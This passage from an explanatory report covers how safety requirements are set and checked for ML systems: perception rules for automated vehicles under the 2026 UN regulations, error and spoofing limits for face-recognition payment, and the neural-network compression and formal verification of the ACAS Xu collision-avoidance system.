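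Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, engineers identify what an attacker might target, rate the possible damage and estimate how feasible each attack is. A sticker put on a stop sign to mislead the classifier fits awkwardly into this process because the attack does not tamper with the car's software. Such stickers may go untested if the cybersecurity team looks only at networks and updates and the safety team looks only at weather and wear.

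None of the four documents gives a miss rate for a pedestrian detector. ISO 26262 contains failure rates, the strictest being fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, but these apply to random hardware faults. Under ISO 21448, developers set a criterion for acceptable risk and justify it.

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-based Systems in Mobility Applications*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023) argued that ISO 26262 and the UN's cybersecurity rules for cars did not address the particular problems of neural networks. They proposed 50 technical requirements or best practices and audited a traffic-sign recogniser against three of them. The audit demonstrates that an outsider can check such requirements on a real network. However, it provides little evidence about the other 47, and passing three checks would not show that the recogniser is safe to use in a car.

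### The UN rules of June 2026

Two sets of UN rules with much the same content were adopted on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, the rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, including real-time perception, decisions and control of the vehicle.

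Neither is in general use yet. UN News (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But under the formal treaty notice for Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July 2026, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

The global technical regulation has no single starting date. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that each member of the treaty is expected to begin a process for putting all or part of the regulation into national law, and that a country that decides it can't must give its reasons. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027. China described national rules based on the draft but with more detailed provisions,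 according to meeting records in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

The rules place five main duties on manufacturers. The first is to run a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. Uber lacked much of this in 2018, and the NTSB criticised its testing division for having no adequate way to assess risk and no staff with a background in safety management.

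Manufacturers must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal made two weeks before the vote would have them document each simulation tool's scope and limits. For perception, those limits would include any difference between a detector's performance on simulated and real images.

The results go into a safety case, which has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the authority that approves the vehicle type reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while an assessor designated by the country reviews it under the global technical regulation.

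Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after release and report on safety. The European Commission has presented research on indicators for this purpose, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. When the car's own perception supplies the distances, these indicators miss hazards the car failed to detect, such as a pedestrian it narrowly avoided hitting.

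The fifth duty is to fit a data recorder. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would require the recorder to store camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That window would have covered the Tempe crash from the first detection onwards. But images alone would not have shown investigators that the system kept changing its classification. They learned this from the system's detailed records, which Uber handed over.

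### Is there a number for the classifier?

The numbers in the UN rules apply to the vehicle and its equipment. For example, the May amendment gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² in connection with the vehicle's fallback to a safer state, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party that prepared the rules later adopted a revised version of this amendment. NHTSA's list of the draft's contents covers the driving task, user interaction, the manufacturer, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but has no separate heading for perception.

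*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, likewise reports that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric for the vehicle as a whole. Inside Global Tech adds that the draft sets no fixed test procedures. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how often its pedestrian detector may miss someone and persuade the reviewer that this rate is acceptable.

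Even the standard for the whole vehicle is open to interpretation. Guidance discussed in July 2026 treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept and has manufacturers explain how they define and apply it, allowing for national differences. Two companies could reasonably choose very different numbers. One might use the German motorway average of one severe accident in 130,000 hours. Another might choose one in a million hours, because the German average includes drivers who were drunk, tired or on the phone, and a competent and careful driver must do better. Showing the lower rate would take nearly eight times as much testing.

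The European Union's earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, contain performance requirements and tests. Because the systems are so complex, manufacturers must also document that their system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios.

### Altered signs and recent incidents

Many studies have shown that stickers or printed patterns can make a sign-recognition network fail, but most tested the network alone, without the rest of the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they did not carry over well to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier studies had suggested.

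One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to make the network miss it in every image during the approach. If failures are independent, an attack that works on 90% of images works on 20 in a row only 12% of the time, though the real figure is probably higher because the images resemble one another. Storing signs also makes it easier to create a sign that isn't there. Again assuming independence, an attack that succeeds on only 5% of images would succeed at least once in 20 images 64% of the time, and one success may be enough for the car to store a false speed limit.

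So an attack success rate measured on single images can overstate or understate the rate against a car, depending on the attacker's goal. The results for commercial cars are reassuring about stickers copied from research papers, but less so about an attacker who buys the same model of car and designs a sticker for it.

Accidental failures have led to official action more recently. In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software in 1,212 cars after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. A human driver would normally notice these objects, but few lists of road users would include them. Salay and Czarnecki's advice to detect obstacles in general, without identifying them, would cover a chain in principle. But a chain is thin, so a laser scanner may receive only a few reflections from it, and engineers still have to decide how many reflections should make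 the car stop.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. If so, the car would have broken the law even if its classifier had correctly recognised everything in view. The missing requirement would then concern context, for instance that a stopped school bus may be letting children off even when its signals are hidden. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

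### Should regulators set a number?

The Tempe investigation supports rules about process. Much of the NTSB's criticism concerned how Uber was run, including how it assessed risks and supervised its operators, and a limit on the miss rate would have addressed none of this. Uber's system could have met such a limit, since it detected the woman early and kept tracking her. A reviewer of the car's safety case might have asked what happens when somebody crosses away from a crosswalk, or why the system should discard an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object.

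Cars also differ too much for a single limit on classifier errors to make sense. A miss rate that is dangerous in a car with one camera may be tolerable in a car that also has radar and a laser scanner. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft because it relies more on performance requirements than on prescriptive ones.

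Some new systems have no separate classifier to test. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the paper says it is hard to see how these systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Investigators in a case like Tempe might have no record of changing classifications to examine.

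The objection is that if a rule sets no measurable standard, a manufacturer can satisfy it with a good document. AAMVA's word "performance" is generous, because each manufacturer writes its own description of the imagined driver whose performance is required. Assessors may disagree about the same evidence, and a company has an interest in describing a driver that its system can match. The United Kingdom has pointed out a more basic problem, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs: some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) its advocacy director called them the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

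The objection is strongest when applied to the whole vehicle. Regulators could let manufacturers choose error rates for classifiers but set the maximum rate of severe accidents themselves. They could also publish a minimum set of scenarios that every safety case must cover, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night. Manufacturers can tune their systems to a fixed set, so reviewers would need to vary the details and add scenarios that the manufacturer has not seen.

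The current proposals focus even more on companies' processes. In October 2026 the Netherlands suggested an "AI management system" that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring through a company's procedures. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to approve a model again after each update. This would suit companies that retrain often, but their own tests would have to catch any new errors before they released an update. A UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments to the rules, and its topics include safety cases, system updates and end-to-end AI.

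## What must a face-recognition payment system guarantee?

Unlike pedestrian detection, face recognition has published error limits, and a company can have an independent laboratory test its product against them. A correct match is also easier to define than a pedestrian, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Payment is difficult because some people will try to pass as someone else, and because the system may have to identify the payer among a large number of customers.

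The bank Revolut tried face payment in three London cafés from 24 to 26 September 2026. Customers who had joined through its app could pay by looking at the terminal, without a phone or wallet, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Revolut pilots facial recognition checkout with no merchant fees*. Revolut gave no date for a wider launch, and its list of announcements, *Read all about it*, showed none by 11 November.

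### From photograph to payment

Revolut (2026) describes how a face payment works in its privacy notice. The customer consents on the terminal, and the camera takes a photograph. Software checks that a live person is there, since a fraudster might hold up a picture, a video or a mask. A network then turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and the system compares it with the customer's stored face, which comes from the selfie they took when they opened the account. If the match scores high enough, the payment goes through. If not, the customer can pay by card, phone or app, and can ask a person to review the rejection. Revolut deletes the new template straight after the check but keeps the photograph in case of fraud or a dispute.

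The system also needs to check the quality of the photograph before comparing it. NIST, the US standards institute, runs public tests of face-recognition software. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) explains that such software works only within a "capture envelope" of pose, lighting, sharpness and similar conditions. In one version, the head may turn or nod by up to 5 degrees and tilt by up to 8. The envelope defines the conditions in which the software can operate, as an operational design domain does for a car.

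A poor photograph can cause false matches as well as false rejections. Grother shows that both become more common as the head turns away from the camera, and that software can give a high score to tiny, blurred images of two different people. A terminal should take another photograph when the first is poor, because a false match could charge a stranger.

### One comparison or a million

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) distinguishes identity verification from identification. In verification, the system makes a single comparison to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. In identification, it compares the face with many stored faces to find out who the person is.

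Identification gives the system many more chances to be wrong. Let $f$ be the false match rate and $N$ the number of stored faces that belong to other people. The probability that none of them matches is $(1-f)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one false match})=1-(1-f)^N$$

According to Grother, Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks a phone by checking for its owner. The same rate gives very different results in a shop, depending on how far the system can narrow the search first:

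| What the system knows about the payer | Faces to compare | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the service has a million customers | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| Nothing; the service has 10,000 customers | 10,000 | 1% |
| The last four digits of a phone number, out of a million customers | About 100 | 0.01% |
| Which customers' phones are in the shop | Perhaps 50 | 0.005% |
| The full phone number | 1 | 0.0001% |

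A false match doesn't always put the charge on the wrong account. If the payer is enrolled, their own stored face will usually score highest, so the system can choose it, or ask for more information if two scores are close. People who aren't enrolled pose the greatest danger, because any match for them is false.

The operator can also raise the threshold, though this would reject more genuine customers. To keep the chance of a false match at 1% among 12 million people, the false match rate would have to be about one in 1.2 billion. The formula is only a guide because it assumes that all strangers are equally likely to match and that the comparisons are independent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* adds that some search software does more than make $N$ separate comparisons, so only a search test can establish its error rate.

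Narrowing the search reduces accidental matches but does little against a fraudster who has chosen a victim, because someone with a mask of a customer can also type in that customer's phone number. A PIN helps in both cases. The fraudster has to know it, and a stranger who matches by accident has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering the right four digits (more if both people chose a common PIN).

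Revolut doesn't explain in its notice how the terminal selects which stored face to compare with the customer's. A customer who presents no phone or card hasn't claimed an identity, so the system must either search the faces of everyone who has joined or narrow the group in some other way. That would be easy in a three-day trial with few participants, but much harder with millions.

### FIDO's limits

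Version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the most detailed numerical limits. FIDO is an industry group that promotes signing in without passwords. It offers four levels of certification, called "BioLevels", for components for personal devices such as phones, and two levels for software that compares a selfie with an identity document.

| Certificate | People in the accuracy test | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted attacks, for each type of attack |
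|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Identity document, level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7%, and 4% over all types |
| Identity document, level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 5% or 7%, depending on the source of the document picture | 7%, and 4% over all types |

A false accept differs slightly from a false match because it is a whole transaction, possibly with several photographs, that ends with the system accepting the wrong person. One passage in FIDO's document swaps the false-accept limits for BioLevels 1+ and 2, but the numbers of people required fit the table.

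The laboratory stores everyone's photographs and compares each person with all the others. With 245 people there are 29,890 pairs. If none of them produces a false accept, the laboratory can claim with 80% confidence that the rate is below

$$\frac{1.61}{29{,}890}\approx 0.0054\%$$

which is within the limit of 0.01%. This is the $3/p$ rule with 1.61 in place of 3, because FIDO asks for 80% confidence instead of 95%. When there are errors, the laboratory repeatedly draws random samples of people from its own data to see how much the rate varies. In FIDO's simulation, a product could have 23 false accepts in 298,900 comparisons and still pass. At 95% confidence, it could have only 17.

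At 80% confidence, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a one in five chance of passing. The zero-error calculation is also optimistic because it treats the 29,890 pairs as independent, although they come from only 245 people, each of whom appears in 244 pairs. For BioLevels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests only 25 people, and the company must provide evidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The laboratory checks the company's report and whether its own test results are consistent with the claim.

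These limits suit a phone that stores its owner's face. If a shop's system has to search for the payer among enrolled customers, a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a 1% chance of at least one false match among 100 customers and a 63% chance among 10,000. A payment company that relied on a FIDO certificate would therefore still have to test the search. It would also need to plan for rejections, because even a system that meets the 5% limit could reject 20 of a café's 400 daily customers, who would then have to pay by card.

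### Accuracy in 2026

The best software does much better than FIDO requires. In 2020, the leading algorithms in NIST's tests failed to match 0.25% to 0.35% of pairs of photographs of the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Their false match rate was one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for police mugshots.

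Accuracy has improved since then. Grother compares algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people would reach. He also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a collection of photographs of 12 million other people and searched it with ten current algorithms. They found him from photographs taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in full profile, though most of them failed on a few other pictures. Photographs of one man can't give an error rate, but they show how much pictures of the same person can now vary and still be matched. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells such software, reports that its latest entry in NIST's search tests made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry.

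Grother attributes the remaining errors to very poor photographs, many years of ageing, childhood and injury. A customer who looks into a terminal at close range avoids the problem of poor photographs, but a bank that never updates the selfie from sign-up will eventually have errors caused by ageing. Grother also warns against keeping old algorithms in use, which could easily happen with terminals that stay on shop counters for years.

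Better photographs won't help a system tell identical twins apart. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of people in the United States, so a service with a million American customers would have about 7,000. FIDO advises laboratories to leave identical twins out of the accuracy test and doesn't include them among the attacks. Grother quotes Apple's warning that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

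### One threshold, different error rates

False match rates can differ widely between groups of people. Grother gives results for one algorithm, with the threshold set for a nominal rate of about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate was 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, about 15 times as high. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was around one in a million or lower.

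The difference becomes more serious when the system searches many faces. If it compares a young man's face with those of 1,000 other young men from the same country, the chance of at least one false match at these rates is about 4% for the Polish group and 48% for the Ghanaian group. So customers in the second group are more likely to be charged for a stranger's coffee, even if the service meets its average target. The operator can't use a different threshold for each group, because a search system usually can't adjust to the person in the photograph, as NIST explains in its guide to search results.

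False rejections and false matches differ between groups for different reasons. NIST attributes many of the differences in false rejections to photography, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people or a camera at the wrong height for somebody very tall or short. Better lighting and an adjustable camera would help. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, partly because some groups may be under-represented in the training images. In its 2019 study, NIST found that for many algorithms, but not all, the differences were much larger in false matches than in false rejections.

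FIDO's optional test of demographic differences covers only false rejections, which must stay below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups. This protects customers from repeated refusals at the till, but it doesn't show which groups are most likely to be charged for somebody else's purchase. A payment company should set its false-match limit for the group with the highest false-match rate and accept the extra rejections, or choose an algorithm with smaller differences between groups.

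### Photographs, masks and deepfakes

FIDO states that the false accept rate gives no information about deliberate attacks. To assess those, laboratories use ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing and reporting on presentation attacks.

The tester sorts the photographs, screens and masks by how they were made. Each production method is a "species", so two models of printer count as two species. The main score is the share of attacks of one species that end with the system accepting the impostor:

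$$\text{attack accept rate}=\frac{\text{attacks accepted}}{\text{attacks tried}}$$

This tests the whole system, because an attack succeeds only if it passes both the liveness check and the face comparison. If the camera doesn't respond to a mask at all, the attempt stays in the total and counts as a success for the system.

FIDO sets the pass marks for tests that use the standard's method. A FIDO laboratory enrols 15 people and, for each person, makes one artefact of each of 14 species, or 210 artefacts in all. It tries each artefact ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total. A product may accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts under the 7% limit, or 22 under the 15% limit.

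Scoring each attack separately prevents good results against easy attacks from hiding a serious weakness. If a system accepted one paper mask every time and rejected all other attacks, it would have accepted 150 of 2,100 attempts, or 7.1% overall. That average looks close to acceptable, but a fraudster would need only the paper mask. The separate scores are still rough estimates. If 10 of 150 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, or even outside that range, because all the attempts involve the same 15 people.

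FIDO sorts attacks into three levels of difficulty. Level A attacks, such as printing a photograph from social media or showing it on a phone, take less than a day and no special skill. Level B attacks take up to a week and some skill, and include paper masks and video of the victim. Level C attacks need experts, special equipment or more than a week, and include silicone masks and 3D-printed faces. Laboratories test six kinds of attack from level A and eight from level B, but none from level C. FIDO's examples also don't include adversarial patterns, such as printed glasses designed to fool the network.

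The test includes deepfakes if the attacker shows them to the camera on a screen. Level A covers videos that cheap tools can make from a single photograph, and level B covers those made from several pictures or from video. More sophisticated deepfakes belong to level C, so the laboratory doesn't test them.

An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video into the data stream, so a liveness check that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of paper won't find either. Some systems make injection harder with an unpredictable challenge, such as a random sequence of coloured lights on the face, which a video made in advance wouldn't show. FIDO requires companies that compare selfies with identity documents to describe their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the description without attempting an attack. In 2024 the European standards body CEN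 published TS 18099, a specification for testing such defences, but FIDO's version 4.1 doesn't require that testing for certification. FIDO says future versions may include penetration testing.

Injection should be harder at a shop terminal than on a customer's phone, because the payment company controls the terminal's hardware. Revolut collects cryptographic device signatures with each payment, which could help show that a photograph came from a genuine terminal.

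### Chinese and European rules

Shops in China have accepted face payment for years, and the country's rules focus mainly on how data is handled. In a January 2020 code of conduct, the Payment and Clearing Association of China, an industry body, asked its members to obtain consent, encrypt face images and store them separately from account details.

In January 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a practice guide on face payment. According to Biometric Update's *China cracks down on facial recognition payments*, shops and other venues may not process the face data from payments, and neither payment companies nor equipment operators may store it unless a law requires them to. Companies may use the data only to verify identity. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 publishes Guide on Personal Information Security Protection Requirements* describes the guide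 as a reference for the companies involved, so it has less force than a law. In 2024 Chinese authorities ordered the Shanghai metro to suspend face payment on more than 800 vending machines because of concerns about personal data.

The Measures that define verification and identification have been binding since 1 June 2025. A company may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and must offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. Face data must stay on the device that collected it unless the person separately consents or a law provides otherwise. The company must assess the risks beforehand and register with the authorities within 30 working days once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. The Measures set no limit on false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, a search of all 100,000 faces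 would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match.

The central requirement of European payment rules is strong customer authentication, which Revolut describes as two-factor verification. The payer must normally provide two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a face. The two must be independent, so that a thief who defeats one hasn't also defeated the other. The United Kingdom kept this requirement when it left the European Union.

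A face alone therefore isn't enough unless an exemption applies, such as the one for small contactless payments. Revolut doesn't say in its notice what the second factor was in the café trial or whether it relied on an exemption. The European technical standards also require a "very low probability" that a device will accept the wrong person's face or fingerprint. They don't set a number, so the company has to choose one and defend it, as with the safety case for a driverless car.

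Revolut's service would meet the Chinese requirement for an alternative to face payment, because customers can always use a card or phone. Revolut also keeps a copy of each payment photograph in its cloud systems to investigate disputes. This would probably conflict with TC260's guide, which lets payment companies store face data only where the law requires it. But without the photograph, a customer who denies buying something has less evidence.

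### A password can be changed, but a face can't

The main objection to face payment is that customers can't replace their faces after somebody copies them. Grother finds faces by far easier to obtain than fingerprints or irises. Pictures are on social media and company websites, and anyone can photograph a stranger in the street. Leaked fingerprints can't be replaced either, but collecting them usually takes access to a database or to something the person has touched.

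Because face payment can't depend on keeping faces secret, its defenders rely on the liveness check to distinguish a customer from a copy of the customer's face, on payment limits to restrict losses, and on refunds to protect customers. European and UK rules already require banks to refund most unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day.

These protections depend on one another, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a service allows five attempts, and a fraudster can spend at most £50 before the bank blocks the account. If a printed photograph succeeds 15% of the time, the most that BioLevel 1 allows, and the attempts are independent, the fraudster has a 56% chance of success and gains £28 on average for a few minutes' work. At 7%, the chance falls to 30% and the average gain to £15, which would be too little to justify spending a week making a paper mask. A £50 limit can therefore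 discourage skilled attacks on individual customers, but the liveness check has to stop photographs almost every time. FIDO's limits are maximums, and a payment company should require a much lower success rate for the easiest attacks.

Per-account limits don't help much if somebody finds an attack that works on every customer. With a million customers and a limit of £50 each, the bank could in theory lose £50 million. In a shop, each attempt requires a person to stand at a counter, often in front of staff, which slows the attack down. An injection attack on phones doesn't have this constraint, so the bank also needs a limit on total losses and a way to switch off face payment everywhere.

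Refunds have weaknesses too. A customer has to notice a false charge, and may overlook £3 for a coffee. The stored photograph would usually settle a dispute after an accidental match, but it could count against the victim if the buyer was an identical twin or wore a convincing mask. A refund also doesn't restore the privacy customers lose when stored photographs leak. Customers can leave Revolut's service and have their template deleted, but the bank keeps payment photographs for as long as its retention policies allow. Those photographs could help an attacker more than pictures from social media, because they show the face as a payment terminal's camera records it.

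For small purchases in shops, the defenders have the better argument, provided that customers can choose another payment method and the bank bears the losses. Their argument is much weaker for large transfers or for opening an account from home, where a successful attack is worth more and the attacker controls the camera.

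## How was the collision-avoidance network specified and checked?

Engineers have already computed the answer the collision-avoidance network should give in each of 120 million situations, so nobody has to define a concept such as "pedestrian" for it. The remaining work is to compress those answers to fit in an aircraft and check that the compressed version still gives them.

The collision-avoidance system discussed here is ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the warning system that large airliners carry today. TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, assumes that pilots respond after five seconds, and advises a climb or descent if the aircraft would come too close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed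 a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advice. TCAS also gave more needless alerts as traffic grew, and engineers found it hard to predict how a small change to one rule would affect the rest. In the early 2010s, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, began supporting ACAS X, which calculates its advice from probabilities.

### How the table is computed

For horizontal manoeuvres, a state is one combination of the network's seven inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the previous advisory. Designers choose a grid of values for each input. They then write a model that gives the probability of each next state after each advisory, allowing for late reactions and for an intruder that accelerates at random. They also assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

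A method called dynamic programming turns the model and the costs into scores. It starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the outcome is known, and works backwards in time:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate penalty, written as a negative number, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The last term assumes the system will choose the best advisory $a'$ from then on.

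Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision scores −1,000 and each second of turning scores −1. In state A, one second before the aircraft could meet, flying on carries a 30% risk of collision and a left turn carries 5%. The expected scores are −300 and −51, so the turn is best and state A scores −51. The program then scores the states one second earlier. In state B, flying on has a 20% chance of leading to A and a turn has a 2% chance. Their scores are −10.2 and about −2, so the drone should already turn. In state C, flying on has only a 1% chance of leading to A and scores −0.51. A turn would score −1 or lower, so the best advisory is "clear of conflict".

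In flight, the system doesn't know its exact state. It works with several possible states, each with a weight $b(s_i)$, and picks the advisory with the best weighted average:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_i b(s_i)\,Q(s_i,a)$$

The table is a complete specification in that it has a score for every advisory at every grid point. But the scores are only as good as the model and the costs. The ACAS X team spent 15 months adjusting its system and re-running the tests.

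The standardised ACAS X uses the table itself. Manufacturers receive the table ready-made and program their equipment to look up the scores. Katz and colleagues mention neural networks only as research into compressing the table, so the networks discussed below are prototypes.

### From two gigabytes to 45 small networks

The full horizontal table for uncrewed aircraft is hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed grid points where the scores change smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller and left 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes. Modern computers can hold that much, but Julian and colleagues explained in 2018 that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. They wanted something that would run on older equipment, for which 120 megabytes would be small enough.

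Two years earlier, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried two ways to shrink the table. One "folds" it by storing similar or mirror-image parts only once. The other trains a neural network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores.

Ordinary training minimised the average error in the scores but often changed which advisory scored best, so the network matched the table's turn advisories only 72% to 74% of the time. The team then penalised errors more heavily when they made the best advisory look worse or another look better, which raised the match rate to between 90% and 94%.

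The versions were compared in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, each weighted by its likelihood. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| | Original table | Most compact folded table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 2 GB | 173 MB | 2.4 MB |
| States where the best advisory differs from the original | None | 11.6% | 2.1% |
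| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed advisory | 0.74% | 1.18% | 0.69% |

The network disagreed with the table in about 2.5 million states but had 18% fewer near-collisions. The team attributes this to the network's advice changing smoothly and sometimes starting a turn slightly earlier, whereas the table's advice jumps from one grid point to the next. The comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because the simulated table used the nearest grid point, while the ACAS X logic that Katz and colleagues describe interpolates between points, which also smooths out jumps. The simulated encounters were also mostly near misses, so they provide little evidence about needless alerts in ordinary traffic.

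A single network took about 100 times longer than a table lookup, so researchers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has five inputs, five outputs and six layers of 50 nodes. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and together they have just under 600,000, about the same as the single network had.

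### Proofs about single answers

Simulations test only the encounters that someone runs. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a tool of the same name that can prove that a network has a property for every input in a region, including values between grid points.

Reluplex looks for a counterexample to the property. Each node in these networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Fixing which of the two each node does would reduce the network to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method can solve, but 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex therefore starts without fixing any node and splits a node into its two cases only when it can't otherwise make progress. After it had split about 10% of the nodes, the bounds it had computed on the nodes' values often determined which case applied to each of the rest. If every case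 leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

One property, the third of ten, is that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\quad |\theta|\le0.06,\quad \psi\ge3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\quad v_{\text{int}}\ge960$$

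$$\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{COC}}(x)>\min_a N_a(x)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder, $\theta$ its bearing, $\psi$ its heading relative to the drone's, and $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ the speeds of the drone and the intruder. $N_a(x)$ is the network's score for advisory $a$. These networks select the advisory with the lowest score, so the last line means that the network never selects "clear of conflict" (COC).

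| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
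| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The team judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. That decision may be right, but it meant setting aside the requirement rather than changing the network.

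Another weakness of the proofs is that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated error, but according to the *Reluplex* paper, this check does not guarantee a correct result.

Property 3 also has little to do with avoiding a collision. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft close a 1,800-foot gap in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways. If both are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network outputs. The proof shows that the network produces a sensible kind of output in this region, but not that it does so early enough.

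### Tracing back from a collision

Checking whether the drone avoids the intruder requires modelling how both aircraft move and which advisory the network outputs each second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) does this for all 45 networks. It assumes conditions that favour the networks, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

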